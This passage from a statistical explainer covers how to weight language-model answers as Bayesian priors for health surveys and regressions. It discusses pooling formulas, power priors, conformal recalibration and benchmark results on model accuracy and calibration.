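With 50 interviews, giving the prior the correct weight reduces the typical error from 6.9 to 5.7 points. With 1,000 interviews, the gain is too small to matter, but the possible harm is much larger. An analyst who counted 500 simulated respondents as real ones would more than double the larger survey's error. Too little weight is safer than too much, because half the correct weight keeps most of the gain.

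In practice, an analyst has to estimate r from other surveys. When Bang and colleagues did this for 128 combinations of model and dataset, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the correct value, and pooling still gave better estimates than the interviews alone in every case. But the derivation requires a random sample. If the people who agree to an interview differ from those who refuse, more interviews will not remove the resulting error, and the model's answers may contain the same error.

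### Errors that sources share

It may seem that two models worth 23 respondents each should be worth 46 together. That would be true if their errors were unrelated. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 in that case and 1 if the two models always make the same error. The average of two equally accurate models has a mean squared error of G(1+ρ)/2, so a second model multiplies the worth by

2/(1 + ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1.11, so the pair is as informative as about 26 respondents, compared with 23 for one model. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping, because the value of their average approaches a limit of r/ρ, or about 29 respondents here. If a weaker model has the same errors as a stronger one plus unrelated noise, it should get no weight.

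The same correlation is an advantage when the office has a real answer to a related question. Suppose the model puts support for compulsory vaccination at 30% for nurses and 35% for care-home staff, and a large survey has found that the true figure for care-home staff is 47%. The office can keep the model's 5-point difference and apply it to the real figure, which gives 42% for nurses. Whatever error the model made about both groups cancels out. If the two errors are equally large on average, the mean squared error becomes 2(1−ρ)G, and the worth is multiplied by

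1/[2(1 − ρ)].

At a correlation of 0.8 this is 2.5, so a model worth 23 respondents becomes worth 57.5. Below a correlation of 0.5 the adjustment makes the estimate worse, because it adds the error on the second question without cancelling enough of the error on the first. The real answer to the second question doesn't have to be exact. If it came from 100 care-home staff, their sampling error would reduce the model's worth to about 37 respondents, still well above 23.

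Repeated answers from a single model also share errors. Suppose ten calls each return a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging the ten distributions leaves the standard deviation at 10 points. Multiplying them, which would be correct if they came from ten experts with independent evidence, divides the variance by ten. The standard deviation then falls to 3.2 points, or to 1 point with 100 calls. If the true share is 40%, the product of the ten answers gives a 95% range of 24% to 36%, which excludes the true share, and further calls only narrow the range around 30%.

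*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) proves that if all the answers share a fixed error, the probability that such a range contains the truth falls to zero as the number of answers grows. In the paper's simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 70% of the time with one answer and 33% with ten.

Multiplying copies of a model's prior can improve the estimate by accident if the prior is too weak. For example, a model might state a standard deviation of 20 points but miss by only 5. Multiplying a few copies then narrows the prior toward the size of the actual error. The estimate is best when the two match, and each extra copy after that makes it worse.

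Moment matching is a safer way to combine repeated answers. The combined mean is the average of the stated means, and the combined variance is the average stated variance plus the variance between the means, so disagreement makes the prior wider. Zou and Liu also consider a model in which each developer's system has its own error. This stops repeated calls to one system from narrowing the prior indefinitely, but it can't be used to detect an error common to every system. If every system answers 30%, nobody can tell from those answers alone whether the true value is 30% or 40%.

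### When a prior helps a regression

A regression estimates a coefficient for each feature, which measures how much the outcome changes with that feature when the others stay fixed. In a regression of blood pressure, for example, the coefficient for age measures how much blood pressure rises with each year. A language model can supply a prior for each coefficient, with mean m and variance τ². The miss, δ, is the distance between m and the true coefficient.

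In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and in standard units, and the outcome has noise with variance σ². The data alone, which is to say a flat prior, estimate each coefficient with a mean squared error of σ²/n. With the informative prior, the posterior mean gives a weight of σ²/(σ²+nτ²) to the prior's guess. This creates a bias of δ times that weight, but it also reduces the variance. The mean squared error becomes

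(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴)/(σ² + nτ²)²,

which is no larger than σ²/n exactly when

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ².

A prior that misses by no more than about 1.4 of its own standard deviations therefore improves the estimate at every sample size. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. A prior that misses by 0.25 helps at any sample size, while one that misses by 0.3 helps only up to 100 observations, and one that misses by 0.5 only up to 5. With larger samples, the last two priors make the estimate worse, although the harm fades as the data accumulate.

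This is the same rule as for surveys, in different units. The prior counts as σ²/τ² observations, and its guess is worth σ²/δ² observations. The condition δ² ≤ 2τ² therefore means that the prior must count as at most twice as many observations as its guess is worth.

A language model's prior can easily improve on a flat prior, but analysts with little data often use a prior centred on zero, which pulls every coefficient towards no effect. If the language model's prior has the same width as the zero-centred prior, it does better only when its guess is closer to the true coefficient than zero is. If the true effect is 0.2, a guess of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.2 does better than a flat prior at every sample size, but worse than a prior of the same width centred on zero.

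Correlated features can also make a model's answer differ from the regression coefficient. When asked how support for vaccination changes with education, a model may describe the overall difference between more and less educated nurses, which is partly due to age. The coefficient excludes the part due to age. Zou and Liu attribute much of the error that models share to answers of this kind.

### Weights for small subgroups

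The office may also want a figure for each district, although some districts have only ten interviews. Statisticians call this small-area estimation. The standard approach, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, combines each area's own survey result with a prediction for that area. As Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, set it out, D is the sampling variance of the area's survey result and A is the variance of the true values around the predictions. The best weight for the survey result is

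A/(A + D),

and the prediction gets the rest. The prediction usually comes from a regression on census or administrative data, but it could come from a language model.

Suppose the predictions typically miss by 10 points, so A is 0.01. In a district with ten interviews and a roughly even split, D is 0.025 and the survey result gets 29% of the weight. If half the respondents say yes and the prediction is 30%, the estimate is 36%. With 100 interviews, the survey result would get 80% of the weight and the estimate would be 46%.

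With many areas, the office can use the survey itself to estimate how accurate the predictions are, which it cannot do with a single question. Suppose 20 districts have 25 interviews each, so that sampling error alone is about 10 points, and the root-mean-square difference between the survey results and the predictions is 14 points. Sampling error accounts for about 100 of the 196 squared points, so A is about 96, and the predictions typically miss the true values by nearly 10 points.

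Analysts can also use the other groups in a survey to make predictions for small groups. In multilevel regression and poststratification, an analyst fits a model that pulls the estimate for each combination of traits, such as age, income and state, towards an overall regression, then weights the results by the known size of each group. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, note that the groups with the fewest respondents benefit most. They also replace independent age effects with priors that pull each age group towards its neighbour. This reduced the bias in their simulations, where older people were underrepresented. A language model's prediction has to improve on methods like these, which don't need a language model.

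The weight A/(A+D) depends on how noisy the survey result is but not on how surprising it is. A district where a scandal has changed opinion gets the same weight as an ordinary district with equally many interviews. If its survey result is 80%, with a sampling error of 5 points, and the prediction is 30%, the standard formula pulls the result down by 10 points. Bhadra and Polson favour the horseshoe prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which gives large departures from the prediction a much higher probability than a bell curve does. Under this prior, the estimates for most districts stay close to their predictions, but a very surprising result is pulled back by only about 2D divided by the gap between the result and the prediction, which is 1 point in this case.

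### Letting the data discount a prior

The power prior was designed for borrowing from earlier studies. It raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that each borrowed observation counts as a fraction of a real one. Misra (2025), in *Foundation Priors*, applies this to simulated data. If π(θ) is the analyst's own prior and L is the likelihood of the simulated answers, the new prior is proportional to

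π(θ) × L(simulated answers | θ)^λ.

A prior built from N simulated respondents counts as much as λN real ones. With a flat starting prior, the 150 yes answers from the office's 500 simulated respondents again give Beta(151,351) if λ = 1, but only Beta(7,15) if λ = 0.04, which adds the weight of 20 respondents. With 5,000 simulated respondents, λ would have to be 0.004 to add the same weight. Misra points out that simulated data cost almost nothing to produce, so with λ = 1 an analyst could always generate enough to outweigh the real data. If the model is known to be worth r real respondents, λ should be r/N.

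Misra also describes how an analyst's beliefs can get into the simulated data. Analysts who expect a certain result tend to rewrite the prompt until the answers look reasonable to them, which amounts to rejecting data that contradict their expectations. One remedy is to collect prompts that different analysts would naturally write and average the resulting priors.

The real answers can help choose λ. The analyst calculates the marginal likelihood (the probability of the real data under the prior) for each λ and looks for the λ that maximizes it. For 25 yes answers in 50 interviews, the probability is 2.0% with λ = 0, 2.8% with λ = 0.01, 2.0% again with λ = 0.04, and 0.2% with λ = 1. The best λ gives the simulated data the weight of about five people, but the evidence for it is weak, since the data are nearly as probable with a weight of zero or 20. One question is enough to rule out treating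 the simulated answers as real, but not to settle λ much more precisely. If 15 of the 50 had said yes, the best λ would have been the highest one allowed, whether or not the match with the simulation was luck. Misra therefore recommends limiting λ even after this calibration.

*AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (Sean O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025; not Tony O'Hagan, who developed SHELF) builds a prior that does not require a formula for how the data arise. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over entire distributions of data, centred on the AI system's output. For each draw from the posterior, a program generates imaginary records, gives random weights to the real and imaginary ones, and calculates the quantity of interest from the weighted mixture. The imaginary records together have an expected weight of α real observations, however many of them there are. For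 a simple average, the pooling formula with w = α gives the posterior mean, but the method also works for medians, regression slopes and more complicated models.

To choose α, O'Hagan and Ročková suggest drawing many new samples from the real data and checking how often the resulting posterior intervals contain the estimate from the real data, which stands in for the unknown truth. The analyst then uses the largest α that still gives the intended coverage. They also show that if α grows in proportion to the sample, a larger survey doesn't reduce the bias from the model's error. For example, if someone always simulated half as many people as they interviewed, the model would keep one third of the weight, and a 9-point error would always leave a bias of 3 points. With α fixed at 23 and 1,000 interviews, the bias would be 0.2 points.

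Lowering α discards useful information along with the error. If a model's estimates are always 9 points too low, correcting them first makes more sense. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, use real answers to adjust the imaginary data before building the prior. To estimate an average, it is enough to match the average of the imaginary data to that of the real answers. The remaining bias then depends on how many real answers were used in the correction. Prediction-powered inference addresses this problem differently.

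In a regression, the marginal likelihood can set the width of the prior and ignore the width that the language model stated. Zou and Liu keep the model's guesses as the centre and choose one variance τ² for all the coefficients. With p uncorrelated features, the solution is

τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the guesses) − σ²/n,

or zero if this is negative. With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.05. If the observed figure is 0.09, τ² is 0.04, and the data get 44% of the weight. If it is 0.30, the data get 83%. In this simple setting with five or more coefficients, the method has a lower total squared error, on average, than a flat prior whatever the true coefficients are. It has no such guarantee against a sensible prior centred on zero.

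The method also needs several coefficients to estimate the prior width, and it gives all of them the same width, so one terrible guess reduces the influence of the good ones. With a small sample, the estimate of τ² can easily be too low. In Zou and Liu's tests with 20 observations, 90% intervals for the coefficients contained the true value between 33% and 71% of the time.

A robust mixture combines a firm prior with a weak one in case the firm one is wrong. For example, the office could give a 50% probability to the firm Beta(60,140) prior and 50% to the flat Beta(1,1). Bayes' rule updates these probabilities according to how well each prior predicted the interviews. If 25 of 50 people say yes, a result with a probability of 0.3% under the firm prior and 2.0% under the flat prior, the firm prior's share falls to 14%. The posterior mean is then 48%, compared with 34% under the firm prior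 alone. If 15 of 50 say yes, the firm prior's share rises to 85%.

Even so, a small sample isn't enough to fully rule out a bad prior. When Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random, so that no model could predict them, the mixture still gave the model's prior about 54% of the weight. The starting probabilities therefore matter most when data are scarce, and the office should base them on how well the model has done on similar questions.

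## Tests against official population statistics

To test a model's priors fairly, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the model has probably never read. Large survey datasets are a good source of these. Statistical offices publish averages for a few broad groups, but anyone with the individual records can calculate averages for much narrower ones, such as women over 60 with asthma who rent their homes. Three research teams have built tests this way, mostly from US data.

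### Questions without published answers

*OpenEstimate* contains 178 such statistics. The 74 that most resemble the health office's question come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and medically examines a sample of the population. Another 43 come from job advertisements on the website Glassdoor. The other 61, about a third of the total, come from PitchBook, a database of company financing, and are not about people.

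A few questions are about an average over a whole dataset, such as the mean weight of US adults. For the rest, a program picks up to three characteristics at random and keeps only the records that have all of them. One such question is about the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program skips groups with too few records. It also skips groups whose average is within 5% of the whole dataset's average, or differs from it by less than the typical sampling error.

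This filter stops a model from scoring well by repeating the national figure. It also makes the questions harder than many that an analyst would ask, since plenty of real subgroups barely differ from the population. The reference values become slightly less reliable too, because a small group can pass both checks by chance. The published algorithm takes an unweighted average of the records, although NHANES oversamples some groups, such as people over 80, and supplies weights to correct for this. A model that gave the exact national figures could therefore appear slightly wrong.

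### A model's prior against a handful of people

*OpenEstimate* compares each prior with small random samples from the same group. The researchers drew five records, used them to update a nearly flat prior, and measured how far the resulting estimate was from the average of all the group's records. This is a low standard because a sample of five gives an imprecise estimate. If weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people is typically off by 20/√5, or about 9 kg. For a share near 50%, the typical error is 22 percentage points.

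The table gives results for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The "model alone" columns show the share of questions on which the model's best guess was closer to the truth than the estimate from the sample. The "model and sample" columns compare the model's prior, updated on the sample, with a flat prior updated on the same sample.

| People or job adverts in the sample | NHANES, model alone | NHANES, model and sample | Glassdoor, model alone | Glassdoor, model and sample |
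|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 77% | 39% | 72% |
| 10 | 55% | 66% | 26% | 70% |
| 20 | 45% | 58% | 17% | 54% |
| 30 | 36% | 51% | 9% | 46% |

On the health questions, the model's estimates beat those from samples of 10 to 20 people about as often as they lost to them. On wages and other job data, the model's estimates lost to those from five adverts more often than they beat them. The PitchBook results were closer to the health results. There, the model's estimates beat those from five records 60% of the time and those from thirty records 38% of the time.

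On average error, however, most of the models did no better than five-record samples, and some did significantly worse. A model can win often and still have a large average error, because a win counts the same whatever its margin, while a few very bad guesses can dominate the average. *OpenEstimate* states in its abstract that the priors are worth about five samples. That figure differs from the worth in respondents defined earlier, which uses squared errors. By that measure, a model whose errors were twice as large as those of a five-person sample would be worth little more than one person.

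A prior worth five people is still useful when the sample has only five people. Adding o4-mini's prior to a sample of that size improved the estimate for 72% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset. With 30 records, most of the advantage was gone. The 46% for Glassdoor is based on fewer than 50 questions, so it is well within chance of an even split and is not good evidence that the prior made estimates worse.

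*OpenEstimate* also checks whether the stated distributions are too narrow or off-centre. Each prior is divided into four equally likely ranges, so a quarter of the true values should fall in each. For every family of models, more than a quarter fell in the lowest range, so the models' estimates tended to be too high. On the health questions, the best models had somewhat more than 80% of true values within two standard deviations of their estimates, compared with about 95% for a calibrated bell curve. The models' stated uncertainty helped predict the size of their errors on these questions, but did not do so reliably on the other two datasets.

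The other models in the results were GPT-4, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The gaps between most of them were small enough to be due to chance.

### Intervals that usually missed

A later test of newer models found much worse calibration. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions. They took 100 from each of four sources: NHANES, Glassdoor, an international dataset of personality tests, and NCD-RisC, a collection of national statistics on conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure. One question was what percentage of Americans said in 2017–2018 that they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models gave a best guess and a 95% interval for each question.

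Between 9% and 44% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and its settings. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and just under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Using these intervals directly as priors would give the model far too much weight. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval that contains the truth 43% of the time is about 3.5 times too narrow. A prior's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior built from Opus's intervals would count as about 12 times as many respondents as it should. Under the pooling formula, such a prior helps only when there are fewer than about 1.2 interviews for each respondent the model is worth, or about 27 interviews for a model worth 23 respondents. The health office has 50 interviews, so using these intervals as priors would make its estimates worse than leaving the model out.

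Some of this overconfidence may come from the wording of the questions. One of the published examples asks for a "95% confidence interval", which usually describes a survey's sampling error. For a share of 30% in a survey of 5,000 people, that interval is only about 1.3 points either side. A model trained on many survey reports might give an interval that narrow, even though its own estimate could easily be off by 10 points. *OpenEstimate* explicitly asked for uncertainty about the population value, and its best models came much closer to the right coverage. The two tests used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show that the wording caused the difference, but the effect of wording would be easy to test.

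The accuracy of the best guesses also varied a lot between models. At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21% of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 37% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Small misses on small shares produce large percentage errors, since a guess of 4% counts as a 100% error if the true share is 2%. Hobor and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate, and the results for Opus and Haiku fit that. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle model in the family, did almost as badly as Haiku. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, was about as accurate as GPT-5.2.

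### Recalibrating the intervals

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much wider the intervals need to be. They did this separately for each model, reasoning setting and dataset, using 30% of the answers to find the correction and the other 70% to test it.

The first step is to divide the model's error on each known question by the full width of its interval. If the model answers 15%, with an interval from 13% to 17%, and the truth is 23%, the error is 8 points and the width is 4, so the score is 2. Suppose the health office does this for nine questions and gets scores, from lowest to highest, of

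0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3.5.

An interval centered on the best guess contains the true value if the score is 0.5 or less. Only three of these nine intervals contained it.

Suppose the office wants intervals that contain the truth 80% of the time. With n known questions, the method takes the score in position (n+1) × 0.8, rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, which is 2. For a new question, the corrected interval therefore extends twice the original width on each side of the best guess. If the best guess is 30% and the original interval runs from 26% to 34%, the width is 8 points, so the corrected interval runs from 14% to 46%.

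The method works because of where the new question's score is likely to rank. The office can't see that score, but it brings the total to ten. If nothing sets the new question apart from the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no higher than 2 and the corrected interval contains the truth. The argument doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or the model's own intervals to be accurate.

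The correction greatly reduces the weight of the prior. If the office had treated the original interval of 26% to 34% as an 80% range, the matching Beta distribution would have had the weight of about 215 imagined respondents. The Beta distribution for the corrected interval has the weight of about 12.

The correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, setting and dataset. The chosen scores were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues say this made the intervals two to five times wider, but the original intervals extend only half their width on each side of the guess, so they actually became about four to ten times wider.

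They recommend at least 15 known questions for each model and subject, but their formula requires at least 19 for 95% intervals. With 15 questions, the formula calls for the score at position 16 × 0.95, which rounds up to 16, but there are only 15 scores. With 19 questions, the office would be using the single worst score, so one unusually large error could make all its intervals extremely wide.

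Conformal prediction also does not change the model's best guess, so the office should subtract any consistent bias first. The coverage guarantee is an average over questions, so the intervals could contain the truth for every rare disease and miss it for many common ones. Exchangeability can also fail without warning, for example if the office calibrates the model on questions about smoking and flu and then asks about attitudes to compulsory vaccination.

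### More reasoning and web searches

Nine of the eleven models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Hobor and colleagues ran them at low, medium and high reasoning settings where available. Across these models, the amount of reasoning was almost unrelated to the size of the error. More reasoning widened the intervals, but not enough to improve coverage significantly. GPT-5.2 was the clearest exception. Its median error fell from 71% of the true value at the low setting to 39% at medium, and it improved little more at high. *OpenEstimate* also found that the reasoning setting made no important difference for o4-mini.

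Missing answers make it harder to compare the low and high reasoning settings. At the low setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its output limit on reasoning and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, compared with 24% at the high setting, where it answered every question. Gemini 3 Pro also appeared to get worse with more reasoning, but at the low setting it left about a fifth of the questions unanswered, and those were probably harder than average.

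Hobor and colleagues tested whether web search improves on a model's memory. They used 25 questions from each dataset and reported results for four models, each of which could make up to five searches per question. Answers with web access were closer to the truth than answers from memory in only 40% of comparisons. The median error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, but that comparison covers only 32 questions and the improvement could be due to chance.

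Hobor and colleagues suggest that searching disrupts models that are already accurate. This explanation doesn't fit Sonnet well, because its median percentage error on the full set of questions at the low setting was larger than GPT-5.2's. Alternatively, a search may return a published figure for a slightly different group, year or definition, and the model may give it too much weight. Searching did the most harm on NHANES questions, where the exact figure is least likely to be published, but the experiment is too small to establish the cause.

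### Asking about one person

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten US datasets about subjects such as health, drug use, household finances, political views and arrests. Each of the 169 tasks covers a whole table, such as marijuana use at every age. In 75 tasks, the table breaks the outcome down by one characteristic, such as age, sex or state. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics and always have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone has diabetes.

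A score of 100 means the model's table is statistically indistinguishable from the real one. A score of zero means it is no better than giving every answer the same probability. For the 94 tasks with several characteristics, the model also has to beat a second baseline, which gives the more common answer a probability of 100% for everybody. Scores in between are the percentage of the baseline's error that the model removes, so a model that scores 33 on a task has two thirds of the baseline's error.

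In the main version of the test, the researchers ask the model about an individual, for example "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", and read off the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". The best model averaged 22 on the tasks with one characteristic and 17 on the others.

These low scores are weak evidence that the models have not learned the population shares, because the models were not asked for shares. Suppose a model has learned that 20% of 16-year-olds have tried marijuana. If it treats the question as being about one unknown teenager, "no" is the answer most likely to be right, and a model trained to give correct answers may put nearly all its probability there. If "no" is the more common answer in every group, this produces the same table as the second baseline and scores zero, so a model that has learned every share exactly could get the same score as one that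 has learned none of them.

Plečko and colleagues also asked for the probability directly, offering the model a choice of 5-point bands. The best scores rose to 41 and 33. According to an earlier version of the paper, the change raised the average score on the 94 harder tasks from 17 to 33 for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 13 to 33 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and from 7 to 27 for Llama 3 70B. The much smaller Llama 3 8B got worse. The bands limit scores for rare behaviour. If 1% of a group has used cocaine, even a model that picks the right band has its answer recorded as 2.5%, which is further from the truth than the baseline's 0%.

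Later studies have found the same gap between answering for a person and describing a population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that when a model played the same person repeatedly, it gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions in an opinion benchmark. The same models could describe the distribution of answers accurately when asked. Jang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the tests by Plečko and colleagues, however, instruction-tuned models did at least as well as the versions without this training. Those tests rounded negative scores up to zero, which may have hidden some of the harm from instruction tuning.

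*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they state a distribution than when researchers sample individual answers. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tend to show the opposite pattern. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, still gave nearly uniform answers on three of five questions, with 97% to 100% of its simulated Americans choosing the same option.

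*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) treats the two kinds of question as separate tasks, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two lead to different conclusions about a group's most common answer. Because the health office wants a share, it should ask the model for one directly.

### The national average as a rival

Even with the better question, the models' scores were unimpressive. Plečko and colleagues compared them with a table that gives every group the true national share, which scored 46 on average. No model reached that score on the tasks with several characteristics, not even GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models on the 63 tasks they attempted.

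The comparison gives the national table an advantage, since the models had to estimate the national share themselves. But an analyst can often look up that share. If the office wants the diabetes rate among low-income men in their fifties, the published rate for all adults would, on this evidence, be a better first guess than any of these models' answers. A model might still improve on the published rate if it were given that rate and estimated only how the group differs from it. Plečko and colleagues did not try this, and *OpenEstimate* compares its priors only with flat ones.

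The results do not clearly show that the models do worse as groups become narrower. Scores did not fall steadily as the number of characteristics defining a group rose from two to five. However, there were 42 tasks with two characteristics, 32 with three, 17 with four and only 3 with five, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The higher scores on tasks with one characteristic are also hard to interpret, because many of those tasks have more than two possible answers and an easier baseline. For the narrowest groups, the reference values are predictions from a statistical model fitted to the survey, since few respondents share all the characteristics.

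The subject made a more visible difference. Models did best on arrests, census data, university degrees and occupations. For three of these four, the agencies publish tables that directly answer the questions, which suggests that the models had read them. Greater certainty on high-scoring tasks would suggest that a model had memorised the answers, but Plečko and colleagues found no such pattern in the two models they checked. Simpler knowledge, such as that most nurses are women, could explain the high scores on occupations just as well.

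Plečko and colleagues tested whether models can learn how common traits are in a population from descriptions of individuals. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,500 short stories about people from a national drug-use survey. Each story mentioned a person's age, sex, race, education and drug use, and together the stories had the same mix of traits as the survey. After training, Llama gave better probabilities on 6 of 10 tasks involving one characteristic, and Mistral on 3. Neither improved on any of the 33 tasks involving several characteristics. Both models are small and 2,500 stories is not many, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a model can work out how common something is just by reading about the people who do it.

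Plečko and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 with web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again.

### Whether the models guess too high or too low

The evidence doesn't show that models consistently err in one direction, so an analyst can't assume that shifting their answers up or down will correct them. The models in *OpenEstimate* tended to guess too high on all three datasets. Hobor and colleagues report that models guessed too low on percentages from NHANES, with a median guess of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Both tests used the 2017–2018 edition of NHANES.

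The questions were different, however. *OpenEstimate* includes averages such as weight and cholesterol, and a model could easily overestimate those while underestimating how many people have smoked. Hobor and colleagues also give their two medians while explaining where the models fail, and they don't make clear whether the medians cover all the NHANES percentages or only those with large errors. If the medians cover only those with large errors, the typical gap is smaller.

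Their other evidence that the models guess low comes from a comparison with answering 50% to every question. The models were closer to the truth on 89% of the personality questions but only 61% of the NHANES percentages. They beat the 50% answer almost every time when the true share was below 20%, and 58% of the time when it was above 50%. The result for shares below 20% is very little evidence that the models knew about the conditions, because a model that answered 18% to everything would beat 50% whenever the truth was below 34%. That model would always lose when the truth was above 50%, so the 58% does show that the models recognised some common conditions as common.

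The newest models in these three tests date from late 2025. Models from late 2026 may well be more accurate, and their errors may be biased in a different direction. The health office's 4-point correction is therefore useful only if the office also asked for percentages in its 40 test questions and used the same version of the model that will answer the new question.

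## Tests on effects: regressions, clinical trials and social experiments

When analysts want to know how two things are related, such as how strongly age predicts heart disease, the unknown is often a regression coefficient. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual model is logistic regression. A coefficient of 0.05 for age then means that the odds of disease rise by a factor of e^0.05, or about 1.05, with each extra year and by about 1.65 with each decade. A normal prior on this coefficient with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a 95% probability that the odds rise by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4 per decade, and less than a 1% probability that they fall.

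Researchers usually rescale each factor so that its coefficient describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. If the ages in a study have a standard deviation of 9 years, the same prior has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.18 on the new scale. A common default on this scale is a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which favours neither direction and allows for very large effects. A language model that can correctly predict the direction and rough size of an effect should be able to improve on this default.

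### Priors from a hundred prompts

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for priors on medical prediction problems. They wrote a description of the expert's role and a description of the task, had a model rephrase each ten times, and paired every version of one with every version of the other. For each of these 100 prompts, the model gave a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The final prior for a coefficient is a mixture of the 100 normal distributions, so it is wide if the means differ or the standard deviations are large.

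One study compared priors from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a compressed DeepSeek-R1 model with the default prior, using five medical datasets and an artificial one. At every sample size, at least one of the three models' priors gave the best predictions. Individual models did less well. For heart disease, many of the priors GPT-3.5 Turbo gave were the same as the default, and its predictions were no more accurate than those from the default prior.

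One dataset was private, so it could not have been in the models' training data. It came from sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia, and the task was to predict urinary tract infections. The researchers had only 371 labelled days, because each label required a urine sample and a health professional's analysis. All three models' priors beat the default prior at every sample size. With about 15 labelled days, a regression with an elicited prior reached an accuracy that the regression with the default prior reached only 220 days later in the study.

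Capstick and colleagues also tested whether the priors elicited from a model match those implicit in its predictions. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 made-up cases, then calculated which coefficients best reproduced its predictions. They repeated this five times for each of the 100 prompts and used the resulting distribution of coefficients to estimate the prior behind the predictions. These implicit priors differed from the elicited ones and were often centred near zero, so the predictions often depended little on factors that the elicited priors had treated as important.

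Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably fix this. When the researchers added 25 real cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's coefficients changed roughly as Bayes' rule predicts for diabetes, but not for heart disease. On two other datasets, its predictions no longer resembled those of a linear model. Newer models may be more consistent, but the result favours using the model's stated prior and doing the Bayesian update in ordinary software.

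### Priors that were too narrow or too wide

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, examined the priors that language models suggested for two regressions. One regression predicted heart disease from six factors, such as age, sex and cholesterol. The other predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. The researchers asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one weak, and for their confidence in each set.

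In the moderately informative sets, all three models got the direction of every effect right, but the widths were much less reliable. For heart disease, many of the moderately informative priors were so narrow that they gave very little probability to the values the data supported. ChatGPT's weak priors were far too wide, and they were centred on zero even though its moderately informative priors had the right directions.

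The researchers scored each prior by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data's own estimate. If the data give an estimate b with standard error v, and the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

ln(s/v) + [v² + (b − m)²]/(2s²) − ½,

and lower is better. For heart disease, Claude's weak priors had the lowest average, 1.07, compared with 2.15 for its moderate ones. For concrete, the moderate priors from Gemini and Claude beat their weak ones, while ChatGPT's moderate priors had an average of 22.5. All three models had put 60% or 65% of their confidence in the moderate set for heart disease, so their confidence was a poor guide to which set to use.

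This score penalises excess width more than an analyst should. A prior that is as narrow as the data's estimate but misses it by two standard errors scores 2, and a centred prior that is ten times too wide scores almost as badly, at 1.8. But the first prior moves the final estimate by one standard error, while the second gets only 1% of the weight and has almost no effect.

None of the priors significantly improved predictions in either regression. Riegler and colleagues expected this, because both datasets were large enough to outweigh the priors. Their test therefore provides little evidence about small samples, where a prior matters most.

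### Stronger rivals than the default prior

Zou and Liu tested small samples and compared the language model's priors with stronger alternatives. They prompted the model for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient. They then fitted regressions on 20 to 100 randomly chosen cases, measured the prediction error on other cases, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. The alternatives were priors centred on zero, including several whose width was set using the data. These priors require no knowledge of the subject, but they can pull coefficients towards zero much more strongly than the default prior does.

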